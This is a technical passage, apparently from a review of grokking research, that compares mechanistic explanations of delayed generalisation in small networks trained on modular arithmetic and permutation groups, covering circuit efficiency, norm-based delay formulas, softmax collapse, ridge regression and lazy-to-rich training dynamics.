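In the modulo 5 example, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 both have the answer 2. At k = 1, the pizza algorithm gives this answer a score of 0.809 for 3 + 4 but only 0.309 for 0 + 2, because 0 and 2 are farther apart on the circle than 3 and 4 are. At k = 2, the two scores swap. When the network adds both frequencies, the right answer scores 1.118 for both pairs and no wrong answer scores above zero. Several frequencies therefore have a second use in the pizza algorithm, because one frequency can give the right answer a high score on pairs where another gives it a low score.

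Zhong and colleagues tested for this dependence on a − b. They reduced the embedding of a constant-attention network to one circle at a time and compared the network's logits with the two formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of all pairs right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The network with ordinary attention got 100% right with three circles.

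They also measured how each logit responds to a small change in the embedding of a or of b. An algorithm that begins by averaging the two embeddings should respond equally to both changes, whereas the clock algorithm generally should not. The average similarity of the two responses was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

Zhong and colleagues moved networks from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm by increasing the share of learned attention relative to constant attention. The switch was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to switch. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

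Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect validation accuracy placed the numbers on circles, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Some embeddings looked like lines or three-dimensional curves. These shares depend on a strict criterion, a score of at least 99.5% on a measure of circularity, and on a sample that deliberately included unusual attention settings. Even so, perfect accuracy on modular addition is poor evidence for either algorithm.

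McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Modulo 91, for example, the only number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime modulus has no smaller factors like 7 and 13, so each frequency only narrows the answer down approximately. With modulus 113 and frequency k = 14, for example, the best-scoring candidates are the right answer and the numbers that differ from it by 8 or 16. Other frequencies favour different sets of candidates, and only the right answer scores well at every frequency.

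Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the two attention designs lead to distinct circuits. They group all the neurons in each learned representation, compare the shapes these groups form across hundreds of circuits, and conclude that the representations are equivalent.

Much of this disagreement depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" should cover. Both methods add up waves at a few frequencies, and that description may be enough for someone who wants to know what kind of solution these networks find. But the two formulas predict that a damaged network will get different pairs wrong, and Zhong and colleagues confirmed that difference by experiment.

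### Other groups

The integers modulo 113 form a group under addition. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining two elements, an identity element that leaves every element unchanged, and an inverse for every element. The permutations of five objects form another group, S5, which Power and colleagues used in one of their tasks. In S5, applying a and then b can give a different result from applying b and then a.

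Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that would work for any finite group. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their product, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network looks up the matrices of its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, which happens when c = ab.

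For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w_k(a+b−c)), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case. Each frequency corresponds to a different representation of the group.

Chughtai and colleagues found two representations in their main network, an MLP trained on S5. The sign representation assigns +1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. The standard representation assigns each permutation a 4 × 4 matrix. Together, the traces of the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the standard representation from the neurons raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, but removing the sign representation raised it only to 0.0009.

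The network learned the sign representation around epoch 250 and the standard one only around epoch 50,000. When redefined for these representations, restricted and excluded loss again separated training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, though the phases partly overlapped.

Chughtai and colleagues then trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups. They report that all the networks used their algorithm, but even networks with the same architecture and data could differ in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. They call this weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles but not specific circuits.

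In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) dispute that the network multiplies matrices. They reverse-engineered one-hidden-layer networks trained on S5 and on S6, the permutations of six objects, and found circuits that they interpret as sorting permutations into blocks called cosets. Each coset is a shifted copy of a smaller group contained in the full group. For example, all the permutations that send the first object to the third position form a coset in S5.

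The two accounts agree that the networks use the group's structure, but the evidence of Chughtai and colleagues is weakest where the accounts differ. They find the product ρ(ab) in the neurons, and their ablations confirm that the network needs it, but not that the network computes it by multiplying matrices. The product makes up only 11% of the variance in the neurons devoted to the standard representation, and they explain how neurons could do the multiplication only for one-dimensional representations.

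### Multiplication in the right order

In the workshop paper *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) argues that listing the numbers in the wrong order made modular multiplication seem at first to need a different algorithm. With that order, the solutions in work Nguyen cites by Doshi and colleagues and by Furuta and colleagues used all the frequencies, with no small set standing out.

For a prime P, there is a number g whose powers give every nonzero remainder modulo P. Modulo 5, g can be 2, since 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm. The discrete logarithms of 3 and 4 are 3 and 2, which add up to 5, or 1 modulo 4. So the product of 3 and 4 is 2¹ = 2, which matches the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo P is therefore the same as adding their exponents modulo P − 1.

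Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113, leaving out zero, with the same architecture and settings as Nanda and colleagues. The model grokked between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen then took the Fourier transform of the embedding with the numbers in their usual order, and again with the numbers ordered by their discrete logarithms. The Gini coefficient in the table below measures how concentrated the spectrum is, from 0 if all frequencies are equally strong to nearly 1 if a few dominate.

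| Measure | Usual order | Discrete-log order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The weights are the same in both columns. A researcher who knew only the usual order would have found no key frequencies to keep or remove, so they could not have computed a useful restricted or excluded loss. Researchers can compute progress measures of this kind only after someone has identified the algorithm.

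Nguyen reports the same pattern for ten primes, and for about 80% of random seeds modulo 113, which leaves about a fifth of those runs unexplained. The evidence comes from patterns in the weights and activations, and includes no ablations like those of Nanda and colleagues. Removing frequency 47, the only odd one among the key frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56, would be a direct test. At the three even frequencies, the waves have the same value for c and 113 − c, because the discrete logarithms of these two numbers differ by 56, half of 112. If Nguyen's account is right, the network should therefore be unable to distinguish the right answer from its negative without frequency 47.

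### Architectures that skip the delay

If the finished algorithm consists of angles on circles, an architecture that favours angles might learn it without a long period of memorisation. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) tested this by rescaling the residual stream to length 1 before each layer and again after each addition, so that only its direction could carry information. Yildirim also fixed the lengths of the unembedding vectors, which limits the size of the logits.

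On addition modulo 113, with ten seeds per setting, ordinary transformers with layer normalisation took 54,160 epochs on average to generalise. Length-limited transformers took 2,480, even without weight decay, and their training and test accuracy rose together. A higher learning rate cut these averages to 7,800 and 820 epochs. On multiplication, the length limit cut the average time to 95% test accuracy from 28,220 epochs to 2,200. Keeping only the five strongest frequencies in the fast addition networks left test accuracy above 99%, which shows that they still used a Fourier circuit.

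Nanda and colleagues' network did not generalise without some form of regularisation, but Yildirim's did once the architecture fixed the length of its internal vectors. Weight decay may therefore be only one way to discourage memorisation.

In a separate experiment, Yildirim did not constrain the lengths and forced attention to be equal across the three tokens. All ten networks with layer normalisation reached 100% test accuracy within 20,000 epochs, and the published training curves, from one seed, show no delay. Equal attention treats a + b and b + a alike, which suits addition.

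This second result does not fit one of Yildirim's explanations, which suggests that networks generalise faster when they avoid the pizza algorithm, described by Yildirim as fragmented and heavy on memorisation. Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in networks with constant attention. If Yildirim's equal-attention networks also use it, it can't be what causes the delay.

On S5, the limit on length had the opposite effect. Eight of the ten ordinary networks with layer normalisation grokked, after about 40,000 epochs on average. All twenty length-limited networks, half with weight decay and half without, fitted the training data but failed to generalise within 100,000 epochs. Yildirim concludes that the constraint helps only when it matches the symmetry of the task, but allows that it may be compatible with S5 in principle. Choosing a suitable constraint requires some idea of the solution,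 and for modular addition that idea came from networks that had already grokked.

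## Ungrokking and the efficiency explanation

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, argue that further training replaces memorised answers with a rule, even when those answers already fit the training data, because the circuit that implements the rule is more efficient. It forms more slowly than a memorising circuit but produces equally large logits from smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. If this is right, a network that has generalised should go back to memorising when its training set becomes small enough.

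### What efficiency means

Suppose a network gets every training example right. The cross-entropy on one example is

log(1 + Σ exp(o_y − o_c))

where o_c is the logit of the correct answer and the sum runs over the wrong answers y. All the differences are negative, so multiplying every logit by the same number above 1 makes them more negative and lowers the loss. The loss gradient therefore keeps pushing the weights up after the last mistake has gone, while weight decay pulls them down.

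These two forces can favour one circuit over another even when both give the right training answers. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it needs a smaller parameter norm to produce a given logit. To compare circuits, they scale them to the same average logit and measure the norm P of each. They don't define efficiency as the logit divided by the norm, because that ratio changes as a circuit gets stronger. For example, in a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ.

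By the same rule, a circuit i with strength w_i has the norm w_i^(1/κ) P_i. Training then minimises

L = L_CE(Σ w_i C_i) + (α/2) Σ (w_i^(1/κ) P_i)²

where L_CE is the cross-entropy, C_i stands for the circuit's logits at strength 1, and α sets the weight decay. If the circuits give identical logits on the training examples, the cross-entropy depends only on their total strength, and the second term alone determines how to divide it. When κ is 2 or more, the cheapest division gives everything to the most efficient circuit. When κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to P_i^(−2κ/(2−κ)). With κ = 1.2, a memorising circuit that has twice the norm of the generalising one ends up with an eighth of its strength.

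This determines where training should end, but a delay also requires the generalising circuit to form more slowly. Varma and colleagues tested both conditions together in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one that was right on all inputs and one that was right on the training inputs but confidently wrong on the test inputs. Gradient descent could change only the strength of each table, and the starting values made the generalising table grow slowly. It began to grow noticeably around step 2,500, and the test loss fell late, as in grokking. The test loss never fell when the generalising table had the higher norm, and it fell without a delay when both tables grew at the same speed. These conditions are therefore enough to produce the curves, but Varma and colleagues built both circuits in by hand.

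Varma and colleagues saw a similar exchange in a real network trained on addition modulo 113. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the parameter norm was at its peak. Until about step 1,500, the norm fell while both circuits' logits for the correct answer rose, so both circuits were becoming more efficient. The test loss started to fall around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. The split between the circuits is approximate, because they attributed to the memorising circuit whatever part of the logits the Fourier waves did not account for.

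### The critical dataset size

To explain why the rule should need a smaller weight norm, Varma and colleagues compare a network trained on D examples with one trained on the same examples plus one more. If the first network predicts the new example, its weights also fit the larger set; otherwise, fitting the example requires a larger norm. Adding data should not make a network more efficient on average, since a network that fits the larger set with a smaller norm would also have been the better solution for the smaller set.

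A memorising circuit needs a larger parameter norm as the number of training examples, D, grows, because it has to store almost every new example, while a circuit that computes the rule already predicts new examples and needs the same norm at any D. With fewer than about five examples, storing the answers presumably takes a smaller norm than computing remainders. The two circuits should need the same norm at some larger dataset size, called D_crit. Grokking should happen well above D_crit and not below it. Some small tables may have fewer than D_crit examples in total.

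The strength of weight decay should not change D_crit, because it multiplies both penalties equally. It should change only how long the network takes to grok. Nanda and colleagues' network modulo 53 grokked only with stronger weight decay. This fits the theory only if the network would also have grokked at the weaker setting with more training.

To measure how large a norm each kind of circuit needs to produce given logits, Varma and colleagues needed networks with only one kind. They trained some on random answers, so there was no rule to learn. They trained others on large parts of the real table and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from Fourier waves. As the number of examples rose, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, but the generalising networks did not.

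This is the relationship the theory requires, but random seeds made a large difference, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones. Random answers may also make memorisation look less efficient than it is, because a network can store one answer for both a + b and b + a in a real addition table but not in a table of random answers.

### Losing the rule again

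If D_crit exists, a network that has learned the rule should lose it when training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained one-layer transformers on the full table of 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training on small subsets of various sizes and measured accuracy on the removed pairs. Training accuracy stayed at 100%. Accuracy on the removed pairs stayed high with larger subsets but fell nearly to zero with smaller ones. The transition was sharp, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as the theory predicts.

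They repeated this on nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and permutations, training for 100,000 further steps on each subset. In many cases test accuracy fell, often to nearly zero. On most tasks, the transition again did not depend on weight decay.

Neural networks commonly lose old abilities when they train on new data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, but these experiments introduced no new data. The networks already answered every remaining example correctly, so fitting the training answers cannot explain why they changed method, but a difference in efficiency between the methods can. One weakness is that the removed pairs had been in the first training set, so accuracy on them before the second stage did not measure generalisation to unseen examples. Varma and colleagues treat the networks trained on the full table as containing only the generalising circuit.

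Near D_crit, the two circuits might also jointly determine the output, in which case test accuracy would improve late, but only to a middling level. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. Their theory allows it but does not strictly imply it, because for some values of κ all the strength is in one circuit.

Semi-grokking was hard to produce. Grokking takes far longer on small training sets, and D_crit is well below the smallest set on which anyone had demonstrated grokking. D_crit also varies with the random seed. Varma and colleagues therefore trained models with ten seeds at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of D_crit, hoping that some runs would have evenly matched circuits. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking when training stopped. One reached a test accuracy of 83%.

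Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% at epoch 8 million and stayed there for 10 million epochs. Then the parameter norm dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had found a more efficient version of the generalising circuit, and they guess that many semi-grokking runs would have grokked fully with more training. Semi-grokking may be a long but temporary stage in these runs, not a final balance between two circuits.

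The two experiments also give different critical sizes. In ungrokking, networks reached a test accuracy of about 70% with 800–1,000 examples, while a semi-grokking run reached about the same accuracy with roughly 2,000. A single D_crit can't explain both results, and Varma and colleagues themselves call the concept oversimplified.

The starting point probably explains much of the gap. An ungrokking run begins with a good generalising circuit, while a semi-grokking run has to find one from random weights. On the small training sets, Varma and colleagues confirmed that networks starting from the grokked weights always ended with a lower training loss than networks starting from random ones. Ordinary training had therefore missed a better solution, so knowing which solution is most efficient isn't enough to predict which one gradient descent will find.

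### Norm and representation

A year earlier, Liu and colleagues had proposed an explanation in *Omnigrok* that uses only the total parameter norm. They trained the network at a series of fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm constant, and recorded the training and test losses. Plotted against the norm, the training loss looks like an L, since it is high at small norms and stays near zero above a certain point. The test loss looks like a U and is low only around some norm w_c.

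A network that starts above w_c quickly finds weights that fit the training data at roughly its current norm, where the test loss is high. Weight decay then slowly shrinks it. If weight decay is the only force left, the norm falls as w₀ exp(−γt), where w₀ is the starting norm, γ is the weight decay and t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The norm reaches w_c at

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. Liu and colleagues confirmed this inverse relationship in a small MLP trained to imitate another MLP. The time it took to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay.

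They used the same idea to produce grokking elsewhere. For handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights. For film reviews, they used 1,000 training examples and initial weights six times the usual size. The network overfitted within 100 steps and began to generalise only at around step 1,000. With the full set of reviews, the training and test losses had similar U shapes, which left no region where the network could fit the training data but fail on the test data.

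Networks grok algorithmic tasks even without enlarged initial weights. Liu and colleagues explain this by a change in w_c during training. With disorganised embeddings, the network needs a large weight norm to fit the table. Once the embeddings have a useful structure, a smaller norm is enough, so the current norm is too large. When they held the norm at a small value throughout training, grokking on these tasks almost disappeared.

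The structure of the embeddings is the subject of an earlier theory by Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022). They studied a small model of ordinary, non-modular addition that gives each number i an embedding E_i, adds the embeddings of the two inputs, and passes the result to an MLP called the decoder. If 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are both in the training set, the decoder has to return 14 for both. If the decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs, it follows that

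E_6 + E_8 = E_5 + E_9

The four embeddings then form a parallelogram. Enough equations of this kind force all the embeddings onto an evenly spaced line, so every unseen sum equals one that the decoder already maps to the correct answer.

The numbers 0 to 9 form 55 unordered pairs. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues calculated that the training set usually determines the line only if it contains more than about 40% of them, or 22 pairs. Trained networks showed a transition at the same point. In their theory, the embeddings approach the line at a rate set by λ₃, the smallest eigenvalue of the system that isn't always zero. Below the threshold, λ₃ is usually zero, in which case the embeddings never reach the line. Above it, λ₃ grows with the amount of data, so learning gets faster.

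In this theory, grokking depends on how fast the embeddings learn relative to the decoder. If the decoder learns fast and the embeddings learn slowly, the model memorises the training pairs. When the embeddings learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster, the model generalises without delay. Grokking occurs between these two cases.

The ungrokking results help to choose between these accounts. According to the parallelogram theory, too few examples leave the structure undetermined. A network that already has the structure satisfies every equation from any subset of the data, so removing examples should not change its embeddings. Varma and colleagues' networks did lose the rule, which suggests that the rule has to be more efficient than memorising the examples, as well as consistent with the data. However, they used a transformer on modular addition, and the parallelogram theory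 describes a simpler model of a different task.

### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, developed the norm argument into a formula for the delay. With V for the squared parameter norm, it says that up to a constant factor

T_grok − T_mem = (1/γ) ln(V_mem / V_post)

Here T_mem and T_grok are the steps at which training and test accuracy, respectively, reach 99%. V_mem is the squared norm when the network first fits the training data, V_post is the squared norm after it has grokked, and γ is the rate at which V shrinks. The formula also implies that this kind of delay can occur only if the norm is larger when the network first fits the training data than after it has grokked.

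They tested it in 293 runs, mostly with a one-layer transformer that trained on half the addition table. These are the results modulo 97, with ten runs at each setting:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean step at 99% test accuracy | V_mem | V_post, or V at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | none | 14,808 | 15,060 |
| 0.01 | 0 | none | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
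| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5.0 | 0 | none | none | 232 |

In the middle of the weight decay range, the norm drops sharply and stronger weight decay shortens the delay. At 2.0 and above, weight decay keeps the network from reaching a high norm. The failures at 0.01 and below are less informative, because Truong and colleagues stopped those runs after 15,000 steps. By their formula, a run with a weight decay of 0.01 would need about 100,000 steps.

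If the formula were exact, the delay multiplied by the weight decay and divided by the logarithm of the norm ratio would be the same at every setting. This number fell from 625 at a weight decay of 0.1 to 434 at 1.0, which is fairly good agreement over a tenfold range. Across seven moduli from 53 to 127, the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. On the task of computing the parity of three bits in a longer string, all 15 runs generalised with no delay, and their norm rose after they had fitted the training data, as the formula requires.

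The dependence on the learning rate is much weaker evidence. The number of steps times the learning rate should stay constant, but it rose from 1.68 to 10.04 as the learning rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001. Truong and colleagues report that a straight line fits the time against the inverse of the learning rate well, but its intercept is about −10,700 steps, so the two are not proportional.

Their explanation of the rate γ also seems mistaken. At their main setting, weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.999 per step. They compare this with the measured shrinkage of V, a factor of 0.9986, and conclude that AdamW speeds up the contraction by about 41%. But V is a sum of squares, so weight decay alone would multiply it by 0.999², or about 0.998. The measured contraction is about 30% slower than that, probably because the loss gradient keeps rebuilding weights that the network needs.

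Truong and colleagues also used the formula to predict the delay as soon as a network had fitted its training data. Over 60 seeds the mean error was 34.6%, and 57 of the predictions were too high. The delays varied by only about 19% between seeds, so guessing the average would have been more accurate. The formula could still be useful in a new setting, where nobody knows the average yet.

### How large a model must be

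Both the efficiency theory and the norm formula assume that the network memorises first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured when that happens. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half the table for modular division, with ten seeds for each combination of model size and prime modulus p.

Song and Ye estimated that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. The training set modulo 113 has 6,328 examples, each with an answer that takes 6.8 bits to specify, so a model would need about 55,000 parameters to store all the answers. Models well above this size still generalised without delay, so having room to store the training answers does not seem to be enough to cause grokking.

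Speed was the better predictor. For each model size, Song and Ye measured how many epochs the model took to learn division and how many it took to fit the same number of random answers. Small models learned the rule before they could have memorised the answers. As the models grew, both times fell, but memorisation time fell faster. Consistent grokking, with a delay in all ten runs, began near the size at which the two times crossed. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the size at the crossing and the size at which consistent grokking began had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the crossing. This offset changed with the training settings, so predictions for new settings must be recalibrated.

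The crossing point supports the efficiency theory's condition that memorisation must be faster. The measurement is imperfect, because a network learning division may also be memorising some of the examples, which could affect how long it takes to generalise.

Song and Ye then fitted formulas to the two times and extended them to larger primes. The training set grows roughly with the square of p, so fast memorisation needs larger models as p increases, and larger models also learn the rule faster. The fitted curves stop crossing at p = 167.89 (95% interval 148.84 to 193.38). Above that value, no model is expected to grok consistently, whatever its size.

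Song and Ye found five combinations of model size and prime that grokked consistently beyond this exact limit, at p = 173, 181 and 191. However, all three primes lie inside the 95% interval, and no model size they tried grokked consistently at 193, 197 or 199. The results support the trend better than the exact limit, and the trend also fits Nanda and colleagues' failure to produce a delay modulo 401.

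### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues consider their theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation. In Power and colleagues' division run, the network grokked without weight decay, and Truong and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases from their formula. Varma and colleagues conclude that their explanation is incomplete but not wrong. They suggest that something else in gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why weaker weight decay slows grokking but does not always prevent it.

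Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, argue that weight decay also prevents a problem with computer arithmetic. Once a network fits its training data, it can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up its logits. This doesn't change which answer ranks first on any input, so it doesn't improve test accuracy. Prieto and colleagues found that after overfitting, the gradient points largely in the direction that scales up the logits, and they attribute the delay in generalisation to this.

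If the scaling goes on long enough, learning stops altogether. Softmax gives the correct answer the probability

p_c = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(o_y − o_c))

In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. A wrong answer whose logit is 17 below the correct one contributes only 4 × 10⁻⁸, so it is rounded away. When this happens to all the wrong answers, the computed probability of the correct answer is exactly 1, and both the loss and the gradient for the correct logit, p_c − 1, are exactly 0. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. Weight decay helps prevent it by keeping the logits small.

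They tested the idea with two changes to training. The first replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits, so that small terms are not lost in the sum. Networks then grokked without weight decay or other regularisation. The second removed the part of each gradient that only scales the weights, and networks generalised quickly. Yildirim similarly found that networks with a limit on the size of their logits learned modular addition quickly without weight decay.

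Prieto and colleagues' account weakens one argument for the efficiency theory. A network trained without weight decay may fail to grok because of rounding errors, rather than because nothing pushes it towards more efficient circuits. In their account, weight decay also limits these errors, so the finding that more weight decay shortens the delay no longer favours the efficiency theory in particular.

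Avoiding the collapse keeps the gradient from vanishing, but it doesn't explain why further training leads to the rule rather than to more confident memorisation. Efficiency remains a plausible explanation even without weight decay. Varma and colleagues cite Lyu and Li, who proved that in certain networks gradient descent alone tends towards weights that produce a large gap between the correct logit and the others, relative to the weights' norm. This is close to the definition of an efficient circuit.

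Rounding is an even less likely explanation for ungrokking. Those networks had already learned the rule and fit the remaining examples perfectly, and a vanished gradient would not by itself have caused them to replace the rule with memorised answers.

Softmax collapse also can't explain every delay without weight decay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict how easily an electric field distorts a molecule, using 200 training examples, no weight decay and initial weights three times the usual size. The test loss dropped sharply only after about 10,000 steps. The network output a number rather than a choice among answers, so its loss did not involve a softmax.

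## Delay from slow training dynamics in regression

When small transformers grok modular addition, they develop a general method for adding during the delay. A model can also generalise late without learning any algorithm. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves this for ridge regression, a classical method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of fixed features and penalises large weights, as weight decay does.

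### Two rates of learning

A model with two weights is enough to produce the delay. Let the model be f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and let the correct rule be y = x₁. The only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and y = 1. Since x₂ is zero here, θ₂ has no effect on the training loss. With very small steps and weight decay of strength λ, gradient descent follows

dθ₁/dt = (1 − θ₁) − λθ₁

dθ₂/dt = −λθ₂

The first weight approaches 1/(1 + λ), and its distance from that value decays exponentially at rate 1 + λ. The second weight decays exponentially at rate λ. Each quantity falls to 1% of its starting value in a time of ln 100, or about 4.605, divided by its rate. With λ = 0.001, that takes about 4.6 time units for the first weight's distance and 4,605 for the second weight.

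| Time | Remaining distance of θ₁ from its final value | Remaining size of θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4.6 | 1% | 99.5% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 36.8% |
| 4,605 | practically 0 | 1% |

On a test input where x₂ is not zero, the leftover θ₂ adds an error of θ₂x₂. The model fits its training example almost at once but makes errors on such inputs for thousands of time units. There is no delay if θ₂ starts at zero. If λ is zero, θ₂ never changes, so the model never generalises.

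The same split exists in any linear model with more features than training examples. The gradient of the training loss is always a combination of the training examples' feature vectors, so it can't change the part of the weights that is perpendicular to all of them. Only weight decay acts on that part, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate. Let Φ be the matrix whose n rows are the feature vectors. Along an eigenvector of ΦᵀΦ with positive eigenvalue s, each step multiplies the distance from the final weights by 1 − η(s/n + λ), so the speed there also depends on the data.

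### What the proof covers

Xu and colleagues allow the m features to be any fixed functions of the input, as long as the feature vectors have a maximum length b. A target model with the same features and weights θ* supplies the labels, without noise. The trained model starts from random weights θ₀ with variance ν² and minimises

(1/2n) Σ (θ·φ(x_i) − θ*·φ(x_i))² + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where φ(x_i) is the feature vector of the i-th training example.

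They prove that training passes through three stages. The training error soon falls below a threshold ε. The test error stays above a threshold c, which is at least as large as ε, long after that. In the end the test error falls below ε too. If t₁ is the last step with a training error of at least ε and t₂ is the first step with a test error of at most c, then with high probability

t₁ ≤ n ln(6b²‖θ₀‖²/ε) / (2ηs)

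t₂ ≥ ln[(m − n)ν² / (2(√(c/σ) + ‖θ*‖)²)] / (4ηλ)

Here s is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ, and σ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the covariance matrix of the features over all inputs. The delay is t₂ − t₁. Halving the weight decay λ doubles the lower bound on t₂ and does not change the bound on t₁, so a small enough λ makes the delay arbitrarily long.

The last stage also assumes that the number of training examples is at least of the order of b⁴‖θ*‖⁴/ε², and that λ is small enough that the penalty doesn't spoil the fit. The weights that minimise the penalised loss are then no larger than the target's. A linear model with weights this small that fits a sample of this size well is unlikely to fit other examples badly.

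In ridge regression, the training loss and the test loss themselves fall at different rates, so this delay is not an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong, unlike the one that Levi and colleagues found in linear regression without weight decay. The test loss still decays smoothly, with no plateau. Xu and colleagues saw a plateau in their simulations only when they replaced the loss with the share of inputs whose squared error was below a threshold.

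The main simulations used 100 training examples, 1,000 independent Gaussian features with variance 1/1,000, a learning rate of 1, a weight decay of 0.0001 and error thresholds of 0.01. With these values, the bounds imply that training error falls to 0.01 or below for good before about step 1,500, while test error first reaches its threshold after about step 12,000. The measured times changed with the settings as the bounds predict.

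The model learns very little during this delay. The target weights have length 1, so the target's output has a variance of only 0.001, and a model that always outputs zero would already pass the test threshold of 0.01. The 100 training examples also cover only a tenth of the 1,000 equally important directions, so the final model recovers about a tenth of the target's squared weight. The late fall in test error comes almost entirely from the decay of the random initial weights. The theorem allows the model to learn more when the features vary much more in some directions than in others. When they vary equally in all directions, its condition on the number of training examples rules out any threshold that a model always outputting zero would fail.

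Xu and colleagues also trained all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network and found that the two times depended on the settings in much the same way. The target was again the zero function, so training only had to remove the function the network started with.

A related analysis by Boursier and colleagues (2025) covers smooth losses in general. Training first fits the data almost as if there were no weight decay, and weight decay then slowly moves the weights to lower-norm settings that still fit the data. Xu and colleagues point out that this analysis does not prove that the first solution generalises badly or that the second generalises well.

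### From lazy to rich training

In ridge regression the features never change. A neural network can change its features, and Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to how late it does so. As long as the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the network's output is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

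Near its initial weights w₀, a network f can be approximated by a model that is linear in the weights and whose features are the gradients ∇f(w₀, x). Training is called lazy when this approximation holds throughout. In rich training, the weights move far enough for the gradients to change, so the network learns new features. Kumar and colleagues propose that a grokking network first fits its training data, perhaps imperfectly, with its initial features, and generalises once it has learned better ones.

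Kumar and colleagues controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. If α is 1,000, the weights have to move only a thousandth as far to change the output by a given amount, so the initial features stay almost fixed. They also subtracted the initial output and divided the learning rate by α², which kept the early pace of learning the same. Large initial weights also make training lazy. In a two-layer network, laziness depended on α times the square of the initial weight scale. This is another explanation for why Liu and colleagues could induce grokking in *Omnigrok* by enlarging the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues removed that grokking on handwritten digits by reducing α, without changing the norm of the initial weights.

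Their main experiment is a regression problem in which the target depends on a single direction β in a D-dimensional input:

y = ½(β·x)²

The network averages N hidden neurons and multiplies the result by α. Each neuron computes h + (a/2)h², where h is the dot product of its weight vector with the input and a is a small constant. If w̄ is the average weight vector and M is the average of the matrices w_i w_iᵀ, the output is

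f(x) = α w̄·x + (αa/2) xᵀMx

To match the target, the network has to cancel the linear term (w̄ = 0) and make M equal to ββᵀ/(αa), which means all the weight vectors must point along β or directly away from it. At the start of training, the vectors point in random directions.

The initial features make linear functions much easier to learn than quadratic ones, so during the lazy phase the network fits a linear function to the quadratic target. This raises the test loss but lowers the training loss, because a linear function can match a limited number of points by coincidence. After one or two thousand epochs, the weight vectors begin to turn towards β, the linear term shrinks, and the test loss falls.

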